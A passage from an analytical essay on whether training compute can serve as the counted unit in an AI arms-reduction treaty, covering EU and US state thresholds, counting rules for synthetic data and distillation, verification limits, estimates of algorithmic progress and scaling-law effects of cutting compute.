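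The American threshold, 10²⁶ operations, is ten times the EU's main one. It first appeared in Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. California then adopted the same number, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Most of the California law's duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A New York law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 copies California's definition almost word for word, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The White House has urged Congress to override state laws of this kind.

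Passing a threshold brings duties such as assessing risks, publishing safety plans and reporting incidents. None of the three laws limits how much computation a developer may use. The original version of New York's law would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but legislators removed that clause in March 2026.

The laws differ most in how they decide what belongs in the total.

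| Computation spent on | European Union (10²⁵) | California and New York (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning by the developer | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Not named, but a general rule appears to cover it | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | Exempt if only the staff learn from them | Not mentioned |
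| Training a larger model from which this one learns | Exempt | Not mentioned |

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of data. Reinforcement learning is training a model by rewarding its attempts at problems. The Commission's guidelines do not mention reinforcement learning by name, but they tell developers to include all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. The model's attempts also resemble private synthetic data, so the computation used for even the unsuccessful ones presumably counts, but developers do not have to include the computation used to train a separate model to grade them.

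Synthetic data, meaning training material that another model has written, can determine whether a model exceeds a threshold. The earlier hypothetical model, with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens, needs 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose a private model with a trillion weights wrote 10 trillion tokens, and the developer kept one trillion of them as part of the training data. At two operations per weight per token, writing all 10 trillion took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission includes the discarded text, so the total is 2.6 × 10²⁵, well above the EU threshold. If only the kept text counted, the total would be 8 × 10²⁴, below the threshold. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, so the developer could reduce the total to 6 × 10²⁴ by publishing the data.

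If a developer abandons a run and starts again from random weights, only the new run seems to count, because the Commission exempts lessons learnt by humans. If the developer reuses the old weights, the computation that produced them also counts. The same rule applies to merged models, so a company that trained ten models with 10²⁴ FLOP each and averaged their weights would have to report at least 10²⁵ FLOP.

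Different rules apply when one company modifies another's model. In the EU, the second company normally becomes responsible for the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For example, it could use 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and stay below that threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications are currently large enough to exceed it. A California State Assembly analysis describes an earlier bill that would have set a separate, fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for fine-tuned models.

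A treaty could settle all of these questions by agreement, as New START settled when a missile began to exist. Existing laws already define when a training run starts to count. In California, a developer comes under the law when it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will cross 10²⁵, which may be before training begins, because companies plan such runs in advance.

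### Why a finished run cannot be reduced

Training compute measures computation that a developer has already used, so a treaty can limit it only for future training runs. Dismantling a missile reduces the number a country owns, but deleting a model doesn't change how much computation was used to train it.

Arms control has limited events before. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but it did nothing about what the two countries had learnt from earlier tests. The European Commission faced a mild form of this difficulty when its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. It did not require providers to retrain older models where retraining was impossible for actions already taken.

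Reducing training compute can therefore only mean lowering the limit on new models. Suppose two countries agree to limit the training of each new model to 10²⁶ FLOP and to halve that limit every year. After four years the limit is 6.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each country still has every model it trained before the treaty, and these may well be better than any it is now allowed to train. The country that was ahead when the treaty was signed stays ahead, which would make the starting date very hard to negotiate.

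The Commission's rule on reused weights would help here by counting the computation behind old weights towards any model built on them. A model already over the ceiling could not then legally receive more training. Old models would stay in use but stop improving through training. Without such a rule, a developer could keep training its best old model and report each addition as a small new run.

The ceiling also applies to each model, not to total training. At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. Under a ceiling of 10²⁵, their owner could train a dozen models a year at the limit, or spend most of the time on experiments that the Commission would not count. A treaty could instead cap all the training done in a country each year, and that amount could fall from one year to the next. Such a cap would be close to a limit on chips, but it would also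 require checking how their owners use them.

Lowering the ceiling also makes violations harder to detect. The next table gives the number of H100s needed to complete a run in 30 days at 40 percent utilisation, and Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of sites of about that size.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed for 30 days | What an inspector would look for |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 96,000 | A very large data centre |
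| 10²⁵ | 9,600 | A site with conspicuous cooling, usually visible to satellites |
| 10²⁴ | 960 | A building with the same chillers as a hospital |
| 10²³ | 96 | A shipping container |

At a limit of 10²⁶ operations, the parties could look for violations mainly by satellite. At 10²⁴ they would need a good register of chips, and a violator willing to wait ten months could reach the limit with about 96 chips. Lowering the limit in steps would therefore begin with the steps that are easiest to verify and end with the hardest.

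So far, political pressure has been to raise thresholds. Fithian's estimate of the chips and time behind GPT-6 Astra implies at least 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP if the chips were H100s running at 40 percent utilisation, which is 40 times the EU's main threshold of 10²⁵. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass 10²⁵ and that the Commission had not committed to an update. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). Raising a threshold makes sense for a law that should catch only the leading models. A reduction treaty would require its parties to lower the threshold even as it became easier for their engineers to exceed it.

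### What the count leaves out

An accurate total can still omit much of the computation behind a model's abilities. The clearest case is distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one. The large model answers many questions, or gives its estimated probability for each possible next token, and the small model learns to imitate it. The small model thus benefits from the large model's training without repeating it. If the large model were the trillion-weight model in the earlier example, trained on 20 trillion tokens, its training would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the Commission would count none of that towards the smaller model.

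New York's legislators tried to close this gap. The original law also covered models distilled from a frontier model, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the threshold as at least $5 million spent on distillation. The amendments of March 2026 deleted that provision. A treaty could adopt a similar rule by treating any model distilled from one above the ceiling as also above it. Inspectors would then need to know where a developer's training data came from, which is difficult when a rival can collect a model's answers as an ordinary customer.

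Reuse creates a similar gap if the parties to a treaty count only the computation they use themselves. Anyone can download the published weights of a powerful model and add a modest amount of training. The Commission's one-third rule would usually attribute the modified model to the original provider, which may be outside the treaty's reach. A treaty would have to count all the computation used to train the weights, whoever did the training.

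The Commission's count also leaves out inference after deployment, although a developer can often get better answers from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem. Better training methods cause a different error, because they produce more capability from the same number of operations.

### Is compute just convenient to count?

Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that American policy settled on compute largely because "hardware chips are countable, and therefore controllable, things." In their account, researchers first found that language models improve fairly predictably with scale. Policy analysts then noticed that advanced chips come from few suppliers, so a government can restrict them. Biden's executive order cited dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but the amount of computation triggered its reporting rules. Gupta and Reddie argue that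 controlling compute, originally a proxy, became the goal over time.

Gupta and Reddie see a strategic problem and a political one with regulating AI by training computation. The strategic problem is that small, specialised systems escape attention. Ukrainian forces use models with only millions of weights, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than one Nvidia H200. A Chinese-origin dataset called Zhousidun trains models to spot radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Training models like these takes far less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The political problem is instability. The Commerce Department announced wide controls on chips and model weights in January 2025 and said within four months that it would rescind them, citing burdens on industry and diplomacy. Gupta and Reddie argue that nobody had defined the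 harm precisely enough for anyone to have to show that it had become less likely.

The examples of small military models are strong evidence against using compute to measure danger in general. They matter less for an agreement about frontier AI, just as a treaty on strategic missiles did not fail because it left out rifles. Gupta and Reddie note that Chinese firms trained leading models on chips that met American export limits, but this is mainly a point about chip controls, because someone could still have counted the computation used in those training runs. The political argument applies much more strongly to a frontier agreement. If two governments cannot say which capability a ceiling is supposed to prevent, each has a strong reason to bargain for a number that favors its own companies.

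Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the threshold is a first filter. The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy but the most suitable one at present, because it combines model size and the amount of data into one figure that developers can estimate fairly easily. They can also know it before training starts, when there is no model to test. A company whose model exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold can then present benchmark results to show that it does not match the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact warrant it.

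Gupta and Reddie reach a similar conclusion. They would keep compute thresholds and have an independent body adjust them as tests show what smaller systems can do. The remaining dispute is mostly about which measure should take priority.

The reply is convincing for regulation, but it doesn't provide a unit for reductions. An authority can use a filter to choose which models to examine, and can tolerate mistakes because someone looks at each case afterwards. In a treaty, the number itself would be the obligation. The Commission can settle a disputed case within the EU, but no body has that authority over the United States and China.

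### Checking the figure and breaking the limit

Training compute does moderately well on the first of the five tests, whether inspectors can count the items. The arithmetic is simple and the parties could write rules for the hard cases, but those rules can change a total more than fourfold, as in the synthetic-data example.

A training run is harder to observe because it leaves behind no structure that a satellite could photograph later. Inspectors must either watch the run or trust the records. Ansari finds that compute rules in the EU, the United States and Britain have relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical check. From 2027, a California state agency must consider each year whether outsiders can verify who is covered by the state's rules.

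Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Ansari also cites software that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from power use, network traffic and similar signals, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. The H100 chip has built-in counters for its operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and an owner could probably tamper with them. By one estimate, a secure meter on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to become widespread.

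The third test is whether the count tracks capability. Training compute does better here than a count of chips because it measures computation that went into a model, while chips may sit idle or be used to serve customers. The link between training compute and capability weakens as methods improve and as developers rely more on distillation and inference. The fourth test is whether a party can give the item up for good, and training compute fails it completely.

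A limit on training compute leaves a company's chips in place, and those chips determine how quickly it could exceed the limit. A company with 100,000 H100s that had stayed within a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 29 days at 40 percent utilisation.

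## Algorithmic progress: the same computation buys more each year

A limit on training compute also weakens over time, even if everyone obeys it. Developers keep finding better network designs, training procedures and data, so a training run of a fixed size produces a better model each year. This algorithmic progress would weaken a treaty that counts FLOP in the same way that multiple warheads weakened the 1972 freeze on missile launchers, by increasing what each counted unit can do.

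Researchers describe it with a quantity called effective compute:

C_eff = A(t) × C,

where C is the training compute in FLOP and A(t) is a factor for how efficiently the methods of year t use it. A is 1 in some reference year. If A triples every year, then a run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years later has an effective compute of 2.7 × 10²⁵. It should produce about as good a model as a run 27 times larger would have produced with the old methods.

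Nobody can observe A directly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compare the usual method of estimating it to the way economists measure productivity. Economists take the growth in output, subtract the part that more labour and capital explain, and attribute the rest to productivity. AI researchers likewise subtract the part of models' improvement that more computation explains, and attribute the rest to better methods. Any error in the compute figures therefore causes an error in A.

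Algorithmic progress is easier to see when there is a fixed target, such as matching the performance of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that is tiny by present standards. By 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms had cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error by a factor of 700, or a factor of about 2.5 per year.

### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60 times a year

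Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) produced the best-known estimate, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, using models from 2012 to 2023. They collected published scores for how well more than 400 models predicted text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. They needed each model's prediction error, date, number of weights and amount of training data, and had all four for 231 models.

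They started from a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of weights, N, and its number of training tokens, D. They then replaced both with "effective" amounts that grow at a constant rate:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀)).

Here Y is the year the model came out, Y₀ is the reference year, and a and b are the rates at which methods get more out of each weight and each token. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the rate a + b. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the formula and chose one that predicted well the error of models left out of the fit. They found that the computation needed to reach a given error had halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain each year. The 95 percent interval for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of between 5.3 and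 1.8 times.

This figure covers only the main phase of training, not fine-tuning, prompting techniques or anything else developers do to a model afterwards.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used tests of ability in place of prediction error. They combined 1,324 results, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one capability score per model, and assumed that

score = k × log(C) + b,

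where k is how much the score rises with computation and b stands for the quality of the methods. To find k, they looked at three families of Llama models from Meta. The models within a family share their methods and data, so the differences between them should come from computation alone. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

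The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from a factor of 1 a year, which means no progress, to a factor of 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which was estimated from only twelve models. The two older Llama families give about 5 and 4 times a year, and Llama 3.1 gives about 20. Computation raised the score less within the Llama 3.1 family, so under the formula, more of the industry's improvement counts as progress in methods. Ho and his co-authors were suspicious of that result but saw no strong reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to about 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

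Other estimates vary just as widely. Cunningham and colleagues list two that cover all of a model's development, including the work after the main training phase: 3.5× per year from Whitfill and colleagues (2025) and 10× per year from Anson Ho (2026). *The Closing Window* cites a range of 3× to 60× per year. The upper end appears to come from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

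The estimates disagree partly because they hold different measures of performance equal. A model can get much better at mathematics through practice problems without predicting Wikipedia any better, so estimates based on tests of ability include gains that the 2024 estimate misses. Some of those gains don't reduce the total computation needed. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in computation for the main training phase, but these models need more computation for every answer. Under a treaty that counted only training, this would appear as a large gain in efficiency, even though developers had partly moved the computation from training to use.

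Catching up should be faster than advancing the frontier, because a developer who follows others can read their papers, train on their models' answers and avoid repeating their failed experiments. Treaty drafters need the catch-up rate to estimate how soon someone could rebuild a capability that existed before the cuts, and the frontier rate to estimate how soon permitted models would exceed anything that existed before the cuts.

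Finally, developers were using more computation while their methods improved, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could lower the total progress in the 2024 estimate about tenfold. Three times a year is still a reasonable estimate for the period up to 2023. Six times a year is closer to the rate that matters for a treaty, but that figure isn't reliable to within a factor of two.

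### What this does to a reduction

If methods improve by a factor of g each year, they offset a halving of computation after 12 × ln 2 / ln g months. The table gives this time for four rates, along with how far a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall in five years to keep permitted models from improving. The last column gives the time a single H100 at 40 percent utilisation would need for a run at the lowered ceiling.

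| Gain per year | Time to offset a halving | Ceiling after five years (FLOP) | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 4 × 10²¹ | 4 months |
| 6 times | 4.6 months | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 4 days |
| 10 times | 3.6 months | 10¹⁹ | 7 hours |
| 60 times | 2 months | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 3 seconds |

The bottom row is hard to take seriously as a forecast, because it would mean that anyone with one chip could reproduce a 10²⁴ FLOP model in seconds. A rate of 60 may describe a period of catching up, but it is difficult to see how it could last for five years. Even the top row is a problem, because it puts the ceiling within reach of one person willing to wait.

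The treaty in the previous section starts with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and halves it every year, so after four years the limit is a sixteenth of the original. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it improves 81-fold in that time, and the best permitted model has about five times the effective compute of the best one permitted at the start. If efficiency grows sixfold every year, the best permitted model has 81 times as much. To halve effective compute every year, the parties would have to cut the limit to a sixth of the previous year's at the lower rate and to a twelfth at the higher one.

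Negotiators could write such a schedule into the treaty, but they would have to choose the rate of algorithmic progress in advance. If they assumed threefold a year and the true rate was sixfold, effective compute at the ceiling would not fall at all. If they assumed sixfold and the true rate was threefold, it would fall to a quarter each year instead of a half. After five years it would be down about 1,000-fold instead of 32-fold, and companies would complain that they had agreed to much smaller cuts.

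The same arithmetic applies to chips. If a country scrapped half its chips, seven or eight months of algorithmic progress at the historical rate would let it train an equally good model in the same time as before. How much this matters depends on the treaty's purpose. If two rivals mainly want equal forces, published improvements help both and roughly preserve the balance, while secret improvements shift it. If they want to prevent a dangerous capability from being developed, even shared improvements defeat the purpose.

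### Would methods keep improving under a cap?

All these calculations assume that progress would continue at the same pace after governments limited computation. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a good reason to doubt this. They trained small models, replaced modern components with older ones, and measured how much more computation the older versions needed to reach the same error.

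Most of the changes saved less than a factor of two, and the savings overlapped. Multiplying them together predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, the type of network common in language modelling before the transformer appeared in 2017, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes not tested in the experiments brought the total to about 76-fold. The trend in the 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

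Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing progress when they made the models larger. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, improve faster with scale than LSTMs do. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, and got a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing computation between model size and data, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributed another factor of 3.7, and changes that help equally at every size contributed 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a total gain of about 3,360, or 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, 88 percent of that total depends on model scale.

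On this account, much of what looks like a steady stream of inventions came from a few whose benefits grew with computing budgets. If those budgets stop growing, that part of the progress stops too. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computation, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. A cap could also keep researchers from recognizing good methods that help only in large training runs.

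This result also makes A less reliable, because its growth depends on which older method is used for comparison. Suppose developers train ever larger transformers with the mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network handles each token. These models become 63 percent more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, but show no growth relative to ordinary transformers because they are always twice as efficient. A treaty that lowered its ceiling in line with measured progress would have to specify the older method, and that choice could decide whether the ceiling moved.

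Cunningham and colleagues interpret these results as progress of about 1.5 times a year for small models. If that rate held under a cap on computation, better methods would offset a halving of the cap in about 20 months. To keep pace with them, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall only to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP over five years.

There are several reasons not to count on this. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, so the factor of 352 depends on a long extrapolation, and a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap. The study stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is nearly 80 times the largest budget in the extrapolation, so developers under it would keep the full benefit of transformers and of anything else that already works at that size. They would lose only the gains from growing further. The 2024 estimate doesn't settle the matter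 either, because Ho and colleagues also tried formulas in which the benefit of scale itself changed, and these fitted almost as well as the one they chose.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that the simple formula for effective compute is wrong, and illustrate the consequences with an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, C) × C.

In this formula, better methods increase capability only until A reaches C. If C is 100 in arbitrary units, raising A from 20 to 100 increases capability from 2,000 to 10,000, and raising A further has no effect. Under a cap, capability would therefore eventually stop rising, even if methods kept improving.

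But they also offer another explanation for the evidence, which is that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because their employers were planning large runs. Nobody had much reason to look for methods that get the most out of a fixed amount of computation, and a cap would give them one. Economists call this effect of incentives on innovation directed technical change. Academic laboratories, which have few chips, already look for such methods to some extent.

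This is a conjecture, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. The 700-fold gain on GPT-2 gives it some support, since that target stayed small and progress still averaged about 2.5 times a year. The support is limited because the people who sped up the training could borrow methods from a fast-growing industry, and because training time can fall without any saving in FLOP when engineers keep the chips busier. Taking the two arguments together, I think progress under a cap would be slower than its historical rate but well above zero.

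A cap might also slow research by limiting its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff at the leading companies grew two- or threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold a year. Methods improved about threefold a year while research effort also roughly tripled each year. In the simplest version of their model that fits this pattern, constant effort adds the same amount to A each year. A would then grow about 6.5-fold in five years, compared with 243-fold if it kept tripling.

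A ceiling on individual training runs would not hold research effort constant, because most research consists of smaller experiments. By one estimate, final training runs took only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computation in 2024. A limit on chips would have the advantage of restricting the smaller experiments too. How far more staff could make up for missing chips is unknown, and the one attempt to measure it that Cunningham and colleagues cite was inconclusive.

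### When AI systems do the research

AI systems could replace the effort that a cap takes away. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would lead to a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up while the number of researchers and the amount of training compute stay the same, conditions close to those under a cap.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one number. They roughly calculate that progress would accelerate by itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate the actual figure at 9 percent, based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, after a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. They think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, which would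 put the true value further below the threshold, but they also think the value is rising.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found similar evidence in an experiment where AI agents looked for ways to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than those of human researchers. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence about what later systems will do.

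For now, AI assistance would probably soften a slowdown under a cap without reversing it, but negotiators of a ten-year treaty could not assume this would stay true. AI systems that do research also run on inference, so a cap on training would not limit their use.

### Restricting the research itself

A treaty could try to stop algorithmic progress by restricting the research that produces it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the MIRI draft treaty on which *The Closing Window* builds. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also prohibit research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or that undermines verification. Work on specific applications, such as self-driving cars, could continue.

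Scher and colleagues argue that the limits on computation would not hold without the limits on research. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the smallest cluster that inspectors need to monitor shrinks by two thirds each year. The draft treaty begins monitoring at 16 H100-equivalents, so after three years that threshold would have to fall below one H100. Eventually inspectors would have to watch ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable even if it were possible.

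Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. A schedule of falling ceilings can allow for a steady trend, but not for an unexpected invention. An entirely different approach to AI might need far less computation from the start.

They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI capabilities, impose losses on industry and end the American lead. Inspections could expose secrets, and a government could misuse the power to track researchers. They argue that uncontrolled development of superintelligence would be more dangerous and would concentrate power even more. Readers who doubt that danger will think the agreement sacrifices far too much. Much of the restricted research also makes AI cheaper and reduces its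 electricity use, so the ban would affect many people who had no interest in building anything dangerous.

Verification would rely heavily on people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, few enough for governments to interview many of them. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would help detect research that the interviews missed. Inspectors would also compare the methods used in permitted medium-sized runs with an approved list, and treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of forbidden research.

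The approved list is the most practical of these measures because it gives inspectors something definite to examine. But it works only for declared runs, and developers would have to show inspectors the training methods they guard most closely. *The Closing Window* adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse monitoring. Governments may also refuse access to classified programs even when those programs involve no forbidden research, and their rivals would then have no way to confirm this. If AI systems did most of the research, interviews with people would reveal little.

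A small hidden team could test many ideas on a few chips, as Gundlach and colleagues did, but it would struggle to tell which of them would work in a large run, and this may help inspectors somewhat. Even so, inspectors cannot count ideas or verify their destruction, as they can with missile silos. Limits on research could slow the erosion of a ceiling, but they could not give a treaty units to count.

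### How long a compute limit could last

*The Closing Window* argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI by limiting computation. Such limits work only while dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are harmless. Better methods undermine both conditions. The paper classifies continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, whereas governments could recover from some other failures, such as tampering with chip monitoring.

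Distributed training, in which separate clusters work on one model, makes the problem worse because a violator could combine clusters that are each small enough to escape monitoring. The paper suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the pattern of data that distributed training would produce, though a skilled violator might disguise it. Since nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model will require, governments may not notice when the limits stop working, so the paper recommends acting early.

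The argument holds for any rate of progress above zero, but the rate determines how urgent it is. Sixteen H100s, the number at which the draft treaty begins monitoring, can perform about 1.7 × 10²² operations in 30 days at 40 percent utilisation. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold each year, they could train a model that matches a present-day 10²⁴ FLOP model after 2.3 years. At a threefold annual improvement it would take 3.7 years, and at the 1.5-fold improvement that Cunningham and colleagues give for small models, about ten.

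## Why halving computation does not halve capability

Even if methods stopped improving, so that nothing offset the cut, halving the computation used to train a model would make it only slightly worse at predicting text. The effect on its abilities is harder to foresee, because some fade gradually while others disappear over a narrow range of computation.

### From computation to prediction error

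A developer with a fixed amount of computation can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find the best split. They fitted the results with a formula of a kind that researchers call a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the model's average prediction error, or loss; N is its number of weights; and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, which comes from having too few weights and too little data. A, B, α and β are fitted constants, and this A is not the efficiency factor from the previous section.

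Training takes about C = 6ND operations, so a fixed C means that D = C/(6N). Substituting this for D and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the best split:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

The best N therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). Putting these back into the formula, both reducible terms vary as

C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

The original values, α = 0.339 and β = 0.285, give an exponent of −0.155. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected values, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, give an exponent of −0.178.

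| | Original fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss after halving computation | +11% | +13% |
| Reducible loss after a tenfold cut | +43% | +51% |
| Cut needed to double reducible loss | 88-fold | 49-fold |

The change in total loss is smaller still. For a well-balanced run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the corrected formula gives a total loss of 1.960, of which only 0.142 is reducible. Halving the computation raises the total by 1 percent, to 1.979. The percentages in the table are less certain than they look because they depend on E, which is 1.69 in the original fit and 1.82 in the corrected one. That difference is almost as large as the whole reducible loss at this size. In both fits, halving the computation adds about 0.02 to the total.

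Real models often depart from the best split. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, explains that the usual ratio of about 20 tokens per weight minimises only the training loss. Many developers train a smaller model on much more text because smaller models are cheaper to run. The earlier hypothetical model has 100 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens, or 100 tokens per weight. Halving its training text would raise its reducible loss by about 10 percent.

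The ratio has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that it barely changed under three readings of the original model sizes, which differed by up to 15 percent. The formula is less reliable at frontier scale. The original runs each used at most about 5 × 10²² FLOP by the six-operations rule, while Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra implies at least 4 × 10²⁶. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in computation widens. The formula also assumes plenty of fresh text. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) adds a term for overfitting, the error that comes from training too large a model on too little data. The new formula gave the best predictions in 16 of 18 tests on larger runs. Both formulas leave out reinforcement learning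 and other later training.

### From prediction error to abilities

A government worries about what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software, rather than its loss, which is its average error on text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models trained on the same data and with the same loss have much the same abilities, even if they differ in size and design. But a small rise in loss can greatly reduce one ability and barely affect another.

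Some abilities improve smoothly with computation. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) tested small models on Psych-101, a collection of people's choices in psychology experiments. As computation multiplied from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, the error on every subtask fell steadily. Halving computation within that range would increase the error by a small, predictable amount.

Other abilities seem to arrive suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right. As its reliability at each step rises from 80 to 90, 95 and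 99 percent, its success rate on the whole task rises from 1 to 12, 36 and 82 percent. A researcher who records only completed tasks sees the ability appear suddenly, though the steps improved gradually. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo found mostly smooth curves when they plotted the same results with continuous measures.

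Scoring methods explain some of the reported jumps in capability, but not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval. Performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain point, even when researchers measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer, which can change by any amount. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes models trained in the same way from different random starting weights. On some tasks their scores form two separate groups, so the average can improve gradually while individual models' scores jump. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also concludes that scoring explains only some cases, and adds that it is still unclear which jumps in behavior reflect a real change inside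 the model.

Performance is hard to predict even when it doesn't jump. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data and found that performance followed a simple trend in loss only 39 percent of the time. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

The dispute over scoring matters less to a treaty than to the science, because many of the abilities that worry governments are all-or-nothing. A network attack that fails at the last step has failed, so the right measure is the success rate on the whole task, even if performance on each step improves smoothly. Halving the computation of the 10²⁴ FLOP run would remove a dangerous ability that appears at a loss of 1.97, but would make almost no difference to one that appears at 2.2, and negotiators would rarely know which case applied.

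The size of the loss also depends on the scale used to measure capability. Halving computation lowers a model's score by about 0.12 points on the scale of Ho and colleagues, which is a ninth of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The best models gained 0.55 points a year, so a halving would set a developer back by about two and a half months.

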